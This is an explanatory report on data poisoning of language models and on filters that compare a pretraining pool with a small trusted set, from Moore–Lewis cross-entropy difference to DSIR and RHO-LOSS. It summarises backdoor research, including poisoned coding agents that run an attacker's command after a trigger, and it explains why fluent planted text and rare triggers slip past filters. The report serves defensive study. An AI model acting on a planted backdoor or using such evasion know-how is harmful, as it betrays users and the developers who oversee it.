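# Filtering poisoned pretraining data by comparison with a small trusted set

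## Poisoned documents, unsafe documents and trusted text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Developers train it in two stages. The model acquires its general abilities in pretraining, when developers adjust its parameters on a very large body of text so that it gives more probability to the words that actually follow. Post-training then uses a much smaller body of example conversations, preference judgements and graded tasks to turn the model into a chatbot, or into an agent that can also run commands and use tools.

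Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web. Crawlers download pages in bulk, and a curation pipeline (a sequence of extraction, language, rule-based, quality and duplicate filters) turns the crawl into a training corpus. The pool is the large untrusted corpus from which a developer chooses training documents.

Nobody can check the pool by hand. A corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the size academic experiments use, contains roughly 75 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,500 years to read it, and commercial corpora run to trillions of tokens. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls manual verification of individual documents "virtually impossible" at this size, whereas companies often verify their post-training data by hand.

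Anyone can edit an encyclopedia article, post on a forum or fill a website with text, and some of that text will reach the pretraining pool. A poisoned document is one that somebody placed there to change what the trained model does.

### What poison can do

Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a strange string of characters or an ordinary phrase. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on corpora in which poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, and tried three backdoors. The first made the model answer in gibberish, the second made it repeat the private contents of its prompt, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The first two still worked after post-training. The third changed the models' output but did not make them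 measurably less safe.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. When the prompt did not contain the trigger, models poisoned to produce gibberish gave output indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models. This is a major reason to examine the training data instead.

A planted false belief needs no trigger, so it can affect any user who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues also planted dialogues that always favoured one product over its rival, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. The poisoned models then leaned towards the planted answer on questions that were not in the poisoned data.

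Poison can also make a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text of which a fraction ε was corrupt, and compared their prediction error on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, an error measure explained below, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it drifted with model size and training time. They prove that a would generically be 2 if the training objective depended smoothly on ε around a clean optimum. They used larger fractions of poison than backdoor researchers do because they were studying overall damage. Such damage takes a lot of poison, and a developer has a fair chance of noticing it in routine measurements, whereas a backdoor may need only a few documents and not affect those measurements.

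### Poisoned and unsafe are different things

An unsafe document teaches harmful behaviour or knowledge, whether or not anyone planted it. Some poisoned documents are unsafe, but many are not. Most unsafe documents were probably written without language models in mind.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) measured how common unsafe pages are in ordinary web data. The study took a million pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered corpora built from it. A GPT-4 model sorted the pages using labels including "toxic", for pages that promote harm or give instructions for it, and "topical", for pages that discuss a harmful subject honestly, such as news reports or guides to suicide prevention.

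| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

These figures are estimates. On 491 pages labelled by experts, the same procedure found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic. Still, the filters used to build FineWeb had clearly left a good deal of unsafe text in place, and legitimate pages on the same subjects outnumbered it by almost three to one. A filter that removes pages based on their subject will therefore remove mostly legitimate ones.

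The opposite case is a document that is planted and harmless to read. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated poison in the form of changelogs, forum answers and other routine software writing. Each document states, as an ordinary technical fact, that a certain trigger goes with a certain command. The command would run an attacker's program on the user's machine, but the surrounding prose contains nothing that a toxicity classifier detects. They mixed this poison into FineWeb at 0.1% of tokens. If the figures in the table hold for their copy, the "clean" part of the corpus contained toxic pages at roughly forty times the rate of the poison, though one share counts pages and the other tokens. Removing all of those toxic pages could have left the backdoor in place.

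### How much poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models are safer from poisoning. Researchers used to state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the corpus, which suggested that they were, because an attacker would need to poison more text to reach the same percentage of a larger corpus. The team pretrained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect as the rise in the perplexity of the model's output when the trigger was present. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text.

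With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. So, at least for this behaviour, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training tokens.

However, producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior to teach a model, and the poisoned documents contained long runs of random tokens, which are easy to spot. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. In a smaller experiment with another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

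The experiment by Hu and colleagues makes the attack harder in both respects. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, turned each into a command-line agent with clean post-training, and then checked for the backdoor. Their main result is a 92.7% attack success rate for the largest agent at a 0.1% poison rate. The trigger in that case was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user's request might well include.

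Hu and colleagues gave the agent about 1,000 requests, drew 32 answers to each, and counted a request as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests by this count. Press coverage repeated the figure, and the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), rightly warned readers that it is not the chance of success in a single answer. That chance was 50.9%, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 37% to 62%. Hu and colleagues argue that the looser count is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This seems a fair measure of danger across a whole population of users, but it reveals little about the risk in any one session.

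| Setting (4-billion-parameter agent, after post-training) | At least one hit in 32 | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path as trigger, 0.1% poison | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string as trigger, 0.1% poison | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string as trigger, 0.0005% poison, one training run | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Success rose with model size. With the file-path trigger and the looser count, it was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, although the middle model's three runs ranged from 24% to 84%. The style of the poison mattered even more. When the researchers wrote it as imitation chat transcripts instead of ordinary prose, success for the largest model fell to 3.2%. The more effective prose version is also harder to filter, because it lacks the recognisable transcript format that a filter could target.

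The evidence for "some effect" at 0.0005% is weak. It comes from a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, and 0.07% of single answers is about 22 out of 32,000. The attack did slightly worse in a run with twenty times as many documents, which the researchers attributed to noise. In every run with only 250 documents, the agents never produced the command. The number of documents that was enough to cause gibberish therefore does not apply to every attack, and a behaviour that must survive post-training and end in a specific action seems to require many more. But 2,500 short documents are very few in a corpus of this size, and the agents never produced the command when trained without poison.

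### Surprise, and the two ways a filter can fail

The filters in question need a number that expresses how expected or unexpected a document is. Cross-entropy is the usual one: the average surprise per word that a language model assigns to a text. If the model gives a word probability p, the surprise of that word is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, and the cross-entropy is their average, 2 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, here 2² = 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely words. (With natural logarithms one raises e to the cross-entropy and gets the same perplexity.)

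If the last word is replaced with an odd string to which the model gives probability 1/1,024, the surprise of that word is 10 bits, the average rises to 4 and the perplexity to 16. In a document of 1,000 words, the same replacement would add only 0.008 bits to the average and raise the perplexity by about half a percent. Perplexity can therefore reveal a page of gibberish, but not a single strange token in a long, fluent page. Zhang and colleagues defined gibberish as text with a perplexity above 100. Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it, so a medical abstract may have a high perplexity under a model trained on football reports and a low one under a model trained on medical journals.

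A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of clean documents it removes. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents in a pool of a million, and a filter removes 2,250 of them along with 20,000 clean pages, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is about 2%. Even at these rates, the filter discards about nine clean pages for each poisoned one, and it misses 250 poisoned documents, which is as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. To leave only 100, the number at which their attack failed, the filter would need a recall of 96%. If the attacker planted 25,000 documents, it would need 99.6%. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that filters "need to have near-perfect recall".

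A filter for unsafe documents can miss a larger share of its targets than a filter for poisoned documents and still be useful. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 81% recall on toxic pages, measured against their GPT-4 labels. Most of its false positives were pages that reported a hateful incident. Removing four fifths of the toxic text in a corpus is worth doing, but the same recall against 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 475 in place.

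### Trusted text

A developer who does not know the trigger or the planted behaviour cannot write a rule to detect either, but may have a trusted set, a small collection of text that the developer has checked or believes to be clean. The developer can then score every document in the pool by how closely it resembles the trusted set and discard those that resemble it least. This method requires no knowledge of the attack. The more general term is reference set, which covers any small labelled collection used for comparison, including a set of known bad examples.

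The method does require planted text to differ from trusted text in a way that affects the score. Random tokens will differ from almost any trusted set, but the fake software notes may not. If the trusted set contains plenty of genuine software notes, the fakes may score just as well. If it contains none, the fakes may score badly, but so may every genuine software note in the pool. The same goes for other rare legitimate text, which is honest writing of a kind that is scarce in the pool or absent from the trusted set, such as text in a dialect or on a specialist subject. A poor score may therefore show only that a document is unusual, not that it was planted.

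## Cross-entropy difference and its denoised form

Filters that compare a pool of data with a small trusted set are older than the concern about poisoned pretraining data. Their main score comes from speech recognition and machine translation, where developers had a little text on the subject they cared about and a great deal on everything else. They first wanted to remove irrelevant text, and later also bad translations that crawlers had collected by accident. None of the researchers in this section designed their filters to stop an attacker.

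### The 2010 score

*Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Moore and Lewis, 2010) deals with the language models that translation systems then used to choose fluent output. These models predicted each word from the few words before it, using counts of how often such sequences occurred in the training text. They worked best when that text resembled what the system had to produce, but developers rarely had enough text of that kind. Moore and Lewis looked for more in a large general corpus. They called the small in-domain corpus I and the general corpus N. In this report's terms, I is the trusted set and N is the pool, although Moore and Lewis trusted I only to be on the right subject.

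Others had already tried the obvious method, which is to train a language model on I, compute the cross-entropy of every sentence in N, and keep the sentences that score lowest. But cross-entropy also depends on how predictable a sentence is in general. Suppose I consists of parliamentary debates. Under a model of the debates, a bland sentence like "He said that it was late" might have a cross-entropy of 6 bits per word, while "The rapporteur tabled two amendments on fishing quotas" might have 8, because its words are rarer. The obvious method ranks the bland sentence higher. But under a model of general news, the bland sentence might have 5 bits per word and the one about fishing 11.

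Moore and Lewis therefore subtract one cross-entropy from the other. Their score for a sentence s is

H_I(s) − H_N(s)

where H_I(s) is the cross-entropy of s under a model trained on I, and H_N(s) is its cross-entropy under a model trained on a random sample of N. They keep every sentence that scores below a threshold T. In the example, the bland sentence scores 6 − 5 = 1 and the one about fishing scores 8 − 11 = −3, so the order is now right.

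They justify the subtraction with a short argument. Imagine that the pool contains a hidden part, N_I, whose sentences follow the same distribution as I. These are the sentences to extract. If s is a random sentence from N, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs to the hidden part:

P(N_I | s, N) = P(s | N_I) × P(N_I | N) / P(s | N)

Here P(N_I | N) is the share of the pool that is in-domain. By assumption P(s | N_I) equals P(s | I), which a model trained on I can estimate, and a model trained on a sample of N can estimate P(s | N). This gives

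P(N_I | s, N) = P(N_I | N) × P(s | I) / P(s | N)

The in-domain share is unknown, but it is the same for every sentence, so it does not affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on the likelihood ratio P(s | I) / P(s | N), whose logarithm is log P(s | I) − log P(s | N). Dividing this logarithm by the length of s and reversing the sign gives the cross-entropy difference, H_I(s) − H_N(s).

The score is only good for ranking. A 20-word sentence with a score of −0.3 bits per word has a likelihood ratio of 2⁶ = 64. If 1% of the pool is in-domain, the formula gives a 64% chance that the sentence belongs to the hidden part. For a 40-word sentence with the same score, the ratio is 2¹² = 4,096 and the formula gives a probability of about 41. The true distributions could not give a value above 1, but both models are only estimates.

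Dividing by length does not follow from Bayes' rule either, since by that rule the longer of these two sentences offers much stronger evidence. Moore and Lewis divided by length because the undivided log difference favors short sentences. Most sentences in a general corpus are less probable under the in-domain model, and each further word tends to widen the gap. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the log difference had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length before division and 0.04 after. Text selected by the undivided difference was not significantly better than randomly selected text.

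### Gigaword and Europarl

Moore and Lewis tested this with Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, as the in-domain corpus (48 million tokens) and Gigaword, a collection of news text, as the pool (3.4 billion tokens). To keep the two scoring models comparable, they trained the Gigaword model on a random sample about as large as Europarl and gave both models the same vocabulary. They then scored every sentence in Gigaword, trained new language models on the best-scoring subsets, and measured how well the new models predicted 2,000 sentences of parliamentary debate from January 2009.

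They compared the difference with the obvious method and with an earlier one by Dietrich Klakow. Klakow's method removes a sentence from the pool and computes how much that changes the probability of the in-domain text under a model of single-word frequencies.

| Selection method | Share of Gigaword in the best subset | Perplexity on Europarl |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 135 |
| Cross-entropy under the Europarl model alone | 36% | 124 |
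| Klakow's method | 21% | 111 |
| Cross-entropy difference | under 7% | 101 |

Models trained on random subsets always had a higher perplexity than the model trained on the full corpus, so the gain did not come from using less text. Perplexity was computed without the words outside a model's vocabulary, and a model trained on a small subset has a smaller vocabulary, which could have skewed the comparison. When Moore and Lewis gave all the models the same vocabulary, the perplexities were 124.8, 110.8 and 101.9, in the same order as before. The "best" subset is the one with the lowest perplexity on the test text itself, which makes each method look slightly better than it is.

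Moore and Lewis called the study preliminary because they had not yet tested whether the selected text improved a translation system.

### The bilingual version

Axelrod, He and Gao (2011), in *Domain Adaptation via Pseudo In-Domain Data Selection*, made that test. A translation system learns from pairs, each consisting of a source sentence and its translation. The three researchers computed the difference separately for each language and added the two together:

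[H_I(source) − H_N(source)] + [H_I(translation) − H_N(translation)]

Their trusted set was about 30,000 Chinese–English pairs of travel conversation, and their pool had 12 million pairs. They trained translation systems on the best-scoring 35,000, 70,000 or 150,000 pairs and measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with human ones. A system trained on the whole pool reached a BLEU of 40.5. Systems trained on subsets selected with the bilingual score all reached about 42.3, which is 1.8 points higher, using at most 1.25% of the pool.

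In the same experiment, the original one-sided score gave between 39.1 and 40.2, below both the system trained on everything and plain cross-entropy, the method it was supposed to improve on. The test set had only 504 sentences, so the exact order is uncertain, but the large advantage in the Europarl experiment clearly did not carry over.

The selected pairs also differed from the trusted set more than one might expect. A language model trained on the travel conversations had a perplexity of 37 on held-out text of the same kind, while the best model trained on selected sentences had 77. The 2011 paper therefore calls the selected text "pseudo in-domain". In a filter, a good score means that a document is closer to the trusted set than most of the pool is, but the document may still differ considerably from that set.

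*Applications of Data Selection via Cross-Entropy Difference for Real-World Statistical Machine Translation* (Axelrod, Li and Lewis, December 2012) tested both versions on larger systems, again with travel text as the target. Adding models trained on the best-scoring tenth of the pool improved Czech-to-English translation of a guidebook by 2.8 points over a system only retuned for travel. It gave no improvement from English to Czech, although the selection scores were the same. The two directions used different translation software and language models of different quality, so the experiment cannot show why the results differed.

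They also measured the effect on text outside the target domain. The retuned English-to-Spanish system scored 31.0 on general news when its translation model used the whole pool, and 28.1 when it used only the best-scoring tenth. A developer of a travel system could accept this loss, but a developer of a general language model has no single target domain and would want to avoid it.

### Axelrod's criticism

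Amittai Axelrod later concluded that the score had structural faults. The main one, which he describes in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Axelrod, 2017), is that it treats the pool as the opposite of the trusted set. A sentence's score improves if the sentence is probable under the trusted model and worsens if it is probable under the pool model, even though the pool is a mixture that contains plenty of text a developer would want.

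If the two corpora come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and there is no ranking. In practice, two models trained on different samples would still differ slightly, and the ranking would reflect sampling noise. A developer has the same problem if the trusted set represents the pool well and only one document in a thousand in the pool is poisoned.

Axelrod's other objections concern the selected set as a whole. The method scores each sentence on its own, so the sentences that pass may all be of one type and leave much of the trusted set's vocabulary uncovered. The score also doesn't show how many sentences to keep, so the developer has to train systems on subsets of different sizes and compare them. Because the score is relative to two particular models, changing either model makes the old scores meaningless, so a threshold that works for one pool cannot simply be reused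 on another.

The small size of the trusted set also makes word counts unreliable. If a word occurs twice in a sample of the pool and three times in a trusted sample of equal size, it appears 50% more common in the trusted set, but the counts are too small to support that conclusion. *Data Selection with Fewer Words* (Axelrod, Resnik and colleagues, 2015) replaced every word that occurred fewer than ten times in either corpus with its part of speech, so that "an earthquake in Kodari" became "an earthquake in" followed by a tag for a proper noun. This cut the English vocabulary from about 470,000 words to 10,000 and gave slightly better translations. Rare words had evidently added little useful information to the score, but replacing them would also hide a rare string that served as a trigger.

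In place of the difference, Axelrod proposed to build the selected set one sentence at a time and always add the sentence that most improves a simple model of the trusted set. If the selection so far contains W_n words, adding a sentence of w words changes the cross-entropy of the trusted set by

ΔH = log[(W_n + w) / W_n] + Σ_v q(v) × log[C_n(v) / (C_n(v) + c(v))]

In the sum, v runs over the words of the trusted set, q(v) is the relative frequency of v in that set, C_n(v) is its count in the selection so far, and c(v) is its count in the new sentence. The first term is a penalty that grows with sentence length. The sum is zero or negative, and is most negative when the sentence contains words that are common in the trusted set but still scarce in the selection. The developer stops when no remaining sentence gives a negative ΔH.

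Santamaría and Axelrod (2019), in *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection*, compared the two methods on German–English data, with 218,000 pairs from TED talks as the trusted set and 17.6 million pairs as the pool. They describe a trusted set as "a pile of data that we already know we like" and the pool as data the developer has no opinion about yet. With two million German sentences selected, the model trained on Axelrod's selection had a perplexity of 193 on the talks, against 289 for cross-entropy difference. The corresponding translation systems scored 27.9 and 27.5 BLEU, so a one-third reduction in perplexity came with a gain of less than half a point in translation quality. This is a reason for caution about the 2010 result, because Moore and Lewis measured only perplexity.

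The comparison also showed that dividing by length does not fully remove the preference for short sentences. Sentences averaged 19 tokens in the talks and 14 in the pool, yet the sets that cross-entropy difference selected never had a longer average sentence length than the pool and usually had a shorter one.

### Scoring noise with a denoised model

By 2018, translation researchers had moved to neural networks, which are more sensitive to bad training pairs than the older statistical systems were. They trained these networks on sentence pairs that software had matched from web pages. In many pairs, a sentence was in the wrong language, or the two sentences were not translations of each other or matched only in part.

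*Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection* (Wang, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Chinese sentence meaning "Where is the bus stop?" paired with the English "Where is the bus stop? For bus 81." Both sides are fluent and about travel, so language models would not flag either. A translation model would give "81" a low probability because nothing in the Chinese corresponds to it. But it would also give a low probability to a correct but difficult translation, and a single model cannot distinguish the two cases.

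They therefore compared two models. They trained a translation model on the whole pool, which they called the noisy model. Then they took a copy of it and trained the copy a little further on a small trusted set, which produced the denoised model. For a source sentence x and a translation y, the noise score is

noise(x, y) = log p_noisy(y | x) − log p_denoised(y | x)

A high score means training on trusted pairs made the translation less probable. Suppose the log probability of one translation falls from −40 to −46 bits, while that of another rises from −60 to −52 bits. Their scores are 6 and −8. The second translation is less probable than the first under both models, but it counts as clean because its probability rose.

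This has the same sign as the 2010 score. In terms of cross-entropy, dividing the noise score by the length of y gives

noise(x, y) / |y| = H_denoised(y | x) − H_noisy(y | x)

The denoised model replaces the model trained on I, and the noisy model replaces the one trained on N. In both cases low scores are good. Wang and colleagues' basic definition sums the difference over all the words, though they mention dividing by length as an option. A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers divides by length and reverses the sign, so that high scores are good, which is easy to overlook when comparing formulas.

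Besides adding the source sentence, Wang and colleagues started the second model as a copy of the first. Moore and Lewis trained a separate model on the trusted set and needed millions of words for it. A few thousand sentence pairs are far too few to train a translation model from scratch, but they are enough to adjust an existing one. Because a model can easily memorise such a small set, Wang and colleagues used a very low learning rate and stopped when the model no longer improved on separate development text.

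### The tightening schedule

A partly wrong pair can still be useful to a model that has learnt little so far, as the Chinese sentence and the first half of the English one are in the bus stop example. So Wang and colleagues did not discard noisy pairs at the outset. At each training step they drew a random batch of candidates, sorted it by noise, and trained only on pairs from the cleanest fraction r_t, where

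r_t = 0.5^(t/H)

Here t is the number of training steps so far, and H (unrelated to cross-entropy) is the number of steps it takes the fraction to halve. They set H to 1.1 million and did not let the fraction fall below 0.2. Training therefore began with all the pairs, was down to the cleanest half after 1.1 million steps and the cleanest quarter after 2.2 million, and reached the 0.2 minimum after about 2.55 million of its 3 million steps.

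Reversing the order, so that training moved from clean pairs to noisy ones, made the final system 2.6 points worse on news and 6 points worse on patents. A noisy-to-clean schedule suits accidental noise but would be a poor defence against planted text, because the model would still train on that text early on.

The full method takes a lot of compute because it makes a new denoised copy of the current model at every step and rescores the candidates with it. For the experiments, the team instead trained one small noisy model and one denoised copy in advance, scored the entire pool once, and stored the scores. The scoring models had 3 layers and the final translation model had 8, so most of the extra compute went into a single pass over the data with small models. The drawback is that the scores no longer reflect the model's progress during training.

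### What denoising achieved

The main pool was Paracrawl, a very noisy English–French web corpus with about 300 million pairs after removing empty and identical ones. The trusted set contained 5,500 pairs from earlier news test sets, or about one for every 55,000 in the pool. The table shows BLEU scores on three kinds of test text.

| System trained on Paracrawl | News | Online discussion | Patents |
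|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, no denoising | 31.6 | 30.7 | 37.2 |
| The same system, fine-tuned on the trusted set | 34.0 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| Trained from scratch with the tightening schedule | 35.2 | 35.6 | 46.9 |

These are large gains from so little trusted text. However, the middle row, which involves no filtering, also shows most of the improvement over the undenoised system (2.4 of the 3.6 points on news and 7.5 of the 9.7 on patents). A developer with a trusted set should therefore compare any filter with the simpler option of training on the trusted set at the end.

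Patent scores rose most, which suggests that the trusted set of news did more than teach the system to translate news. The size of the gain seems to depend on how dirty the pool is. On a cleaner corpus of 36 million pairs, fine-tuning on the trusted set changed nothing, and the schedule added only 0.4 to 0.7 points, which was statistically significant only on news.

Wang and colleagues also compared the noise score with human judgement. Raters graded 2,000 sentence pairs from the cleaner corpus on a scale from 0 to 4, by how much meaning the two sentences shared. The average grade of the remaining pairs rose as the team tightened the selection.

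### The control with plain language models

The most important experiment for pretraining is a control near the end of the 2018 paper. Wang and colleagues replaced the two translation models with two plain language models, which see no source sentence. One was trained on the pool, and the other was a copy of it fine-tuned on trusted text. They selected the best-scoring 20% of Paracrawl with each method and continued training the undenoised system on each selection.

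| Text used for further training | News | Online discussion | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 | 37.2 |
| Best 20% by translation models | 34.3 | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Best 20% by language models | 31.8 | 30.5 | 35.4 |

The language models did not detect any noise that mattered. The system's performance did not change on news and discussion, and it fell on patents. The average human grade also did not rise when the team tightened the selection by language model score.

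The control was not perfectly matched. The fine-tuned language model never improved on the development text, which came from later years of news, so the team had to set aside 1,000 trusted pairs as new development text. A better language model could conceivably have done somewhat better, but the gap of more than 10 points on patents is much too wide for this to be a likely explanation.

A better explanation is that the two kinds of score measure different things. *Dynamically Composing Domain-Data Selection with Clean-Data Selection by "Co-Curricular Learning"* (Wang, Caswell and Chelba, 2019) illustrates this with three English–Chinese pairs: a correctly translated question about a train station, an inexactly translated request for two window seats, and a correctly translated sentence about who tends to catch a disease. If the target is travel, a score based on language models ranks the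 disease sentence last, while a score based on translation models ranks the window-seat request last. The paper's method uses both scores because neither can replace the other.

The same distinction could explain the drop on patents. Given a patent sentence as its source, a translation model assigns higher probability to patent vocabulary in the translation, so the unusual subject lowers the pair's score only a little. A language model has no source sentence, so the comparison with trusted news penalises the sentence for its subject. If so, the control selected text that resembled news and removed patent-like text the system could have learnt from. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the drop to bias in the selected data.

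Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Dual Conditional Cross-Entropy Filtering of Noisy Parallel Corpora*, reached a similar view independently. He trained two translation models on clean data, one for each direction, and scored each pair by

|H_A(y | x) − H_B(x | y)| + ½ [H_A(y | x) + H_B(x | y)]

which is low when both models find the pair probable and agree about it. He called this the "missing adequacy component" of the 2010 method, by which he meant that cross-entropy difference can judge whether a sentence is fluent but not whether it is a correct translation. On a German–English web corpus, random selection gave 16.2 BLEU, removing pairs in the wrong languages gave 26.6, and adding the two-way score gave 35.1.

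Junczys-Dowmunt then added cross-entropy difference as a filter, because lists of dates, runs of punctuation and badly formed text had survived the other filters. The result rose to 36.0. He tried the difference only in combination with those filters, and both his trusted text and his test text were news, so part of this small gain may come from the shared subject. But the experiment suggests that the difference is useful for finding defects that are visible in the text alone.

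### Documents without a source sentence

A pretraining document has no source text x, so a filter can compute log p(y) for it but not log p(y | x). The denoised score for pretraining text therefore uses plain language models, the version that failed in the control. *CoLoR-Filter*, a selector for language model pretraining data published in 2024, uses this version, with a base model and a copy fine-tuned on the target data.

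The control does not prove that this version is useless for pretraining. Most of the noise that mattered in translation was a mismatch between a sentence and its translation, which a single document cannot have. Gibberish and boilerplate are visible in the document itself, and the comparison may well catch them. A fluent document that makes a false claim about an ordinary subject is closer to the bus stop example, but it has no source sentence to reveal the error, so catching it would require knowing the relevant facts. The fake software notes that Hu and colleagues planted are of this type.

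Language models have also changed a great deal since 2018. They condition on all the earlier text in a document, and a large model has learned many facts, so it may assign a false statement a lower probability than a true one. The denoised score would reflect this only if fine-tuning on trusted text lowered the false statement's probability, because the score is zero when both models assign the statement the same probability.

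## Later scores that compare a corpus with a reference set

Developers of pretraining corpora face the translators' problem on a larger scale. Their pools contain billions of documents, so even a single pass with a small neural network takes a lot of compute, and they usually have no single target subject. Since 2022, researchers have adapted the 2010 comparison to use word counts (which take little compute), pairs of neural networks, or classifiers, aiming for models that perform better or cost less to train.

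### DSIR: word counts and resampling

In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) returned to counting words. Their method, DSIR, lists a document's single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so "Alice is eating" gives five items: "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". A hash function then puts each item in one of 10,000 buckets, chosen arbitrarily but always the same for a given item.

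Let p_j be the share of the reference set's items that fall into bucket j, q_j the same share for the pool, and z_j the number of the document's items in that bucket. The document's importance weight w satisfies

log w = Σ_j z_j × log(p_j / q_j)

Each item from a bucket that is twice as common in the reference set as in the pool doubles a document's weight. A document with three such items, and one from a bucket four times as common in the pool, has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 / 4 = 2. The weight is Moore and Lewis's likelihood ratio with a cruder language model, and Xie and colleagues call the version that keeps the highest weights "a form of Moore-Lewis selection".

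DSIR added resampling. It draws documents at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, instead of keeping those with the highest weights. Suppose the reference set is half careful explanations and half chatty posts, while the pool is 5% explanations, 50% chatty posts and 45% other text. The weights are then 10 for explanations, 1 for chatty posts and 0 for the rest. Resampling gives half explanations and half chatty posts, like the reference set, whereas keeping the top 5% gives only explanations.

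DSIR needs no neural network. On one machine with 96 processor cores, it selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a public corpus of mixed sources, in 4.5 hours. To select data for a general-purpose model, Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia and books as the reference set. They trained small models on the selected text and tested them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The average score was 82.3 with DSIR, 81.4 when they kept the documents with the highest weights instead of resampling, and 80.3 with random selection.

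The DSIR researchers also selected text for eight specialised tasks, using unlabelled examples from each task as the reference set. These selections worked about as well as a corpus that experts had compiled by hand. But when the researchers used the worst of the eight selections for each task, performance fell by 6% on average, and by 30% in the worst case. A poorly matched reference set can therefore lower performance by more than DSIR raises it over random selection.

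DSIR also brought back a bias towards short documents that Moore and Lewis had fixed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that the published score adds up the log ratios without dividing by length. The ratios are mostly negative for typical pool text, so longer documents tend to score lower. If the ratios average −0.1 per item, a document of 100 words, which has about 200 items, has a log weight of −20, and one of 1,000 words has about −200. This could hardly affect Xie and colleagues' own results, because they had cut the Pile into pieces of 128 words. It does affect whole web pages, so the 2026 paper also tests a version that uses the average log ratio.

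The buckets also make poison harder to catch. A trigger string that occurs nowhere else still shares its bucket with many ordinary words and word pairs, so it contributes whatever log ratio they have.

### RHO-LOSS: skipping what cannot be learnt

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) wanted to shorten training by skipping useless examples. They worked mainly on image classification, where many web-scraped pictures have wrong labels. An example's loss is the model's error on it, which for a language model is the cross-entropy. Choosing the examples with the highest loss can find those the model has most to learn from, but it also selects wrongly labelled ones.

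Their score, RHO-LOSS, compares the model in training with a second model, trained on a separate held-out set:

score(x) = loss of the current model on x − loss of the held-out model on x

At each step, training uses the candidates with the highest scores. An example the current model already predicts well might have a loss of 0.2 under that model and 0.1 under the held-out model, which gives a score of 0.1. A wrongly labelled example might have losses of 5.0 and 5.2, and a score of −0.2. One that only the held-out model predicts well might have losses of 3.0 and 0.5, and a score of 2.5.

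The formula is meant to find the example that would most reduce the error on the held-out set if the model trained on it. Finding it directly would require a trial training step for every candidate. By Bayes' rule, the best example is also the one whose loss would fall most if the model were trained on the held-out set as well, so the score can be calculated by comparing the current model with a second one. Strictly, the second model should be trained on both the held-out set and everything the current model has been trained on. Mindermann and colleagues used a small model trained on the held-out set alone. On an easy image dataset, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from the most exact version they could run.

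*No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three sources of extra computation: training the held-out model, running it once over all the training data, and scoring candidates during training. Developers can reuse the results of the first two across many training runs, but they must repeat the scoring in each one. Mindermann and colleagues scored ten candidates for each example they used. A training step takes about three times as much computation as a scoring pass, so scoring took over three times as much as training, though separate machines can do it in parallel.

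The main test used Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing pictures scraped from the web, many with wrong labels. RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random order to reach the same accuracy, and it finished at 72% instead of 70%. Even counting the scoring, it used 2.7 times less computation to reach random order's best accuracy. In a controlled test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels. Final accuracy was 91% with RHO-LOSS, 85% with random order, and 28% when training used the examples with the highest loss.

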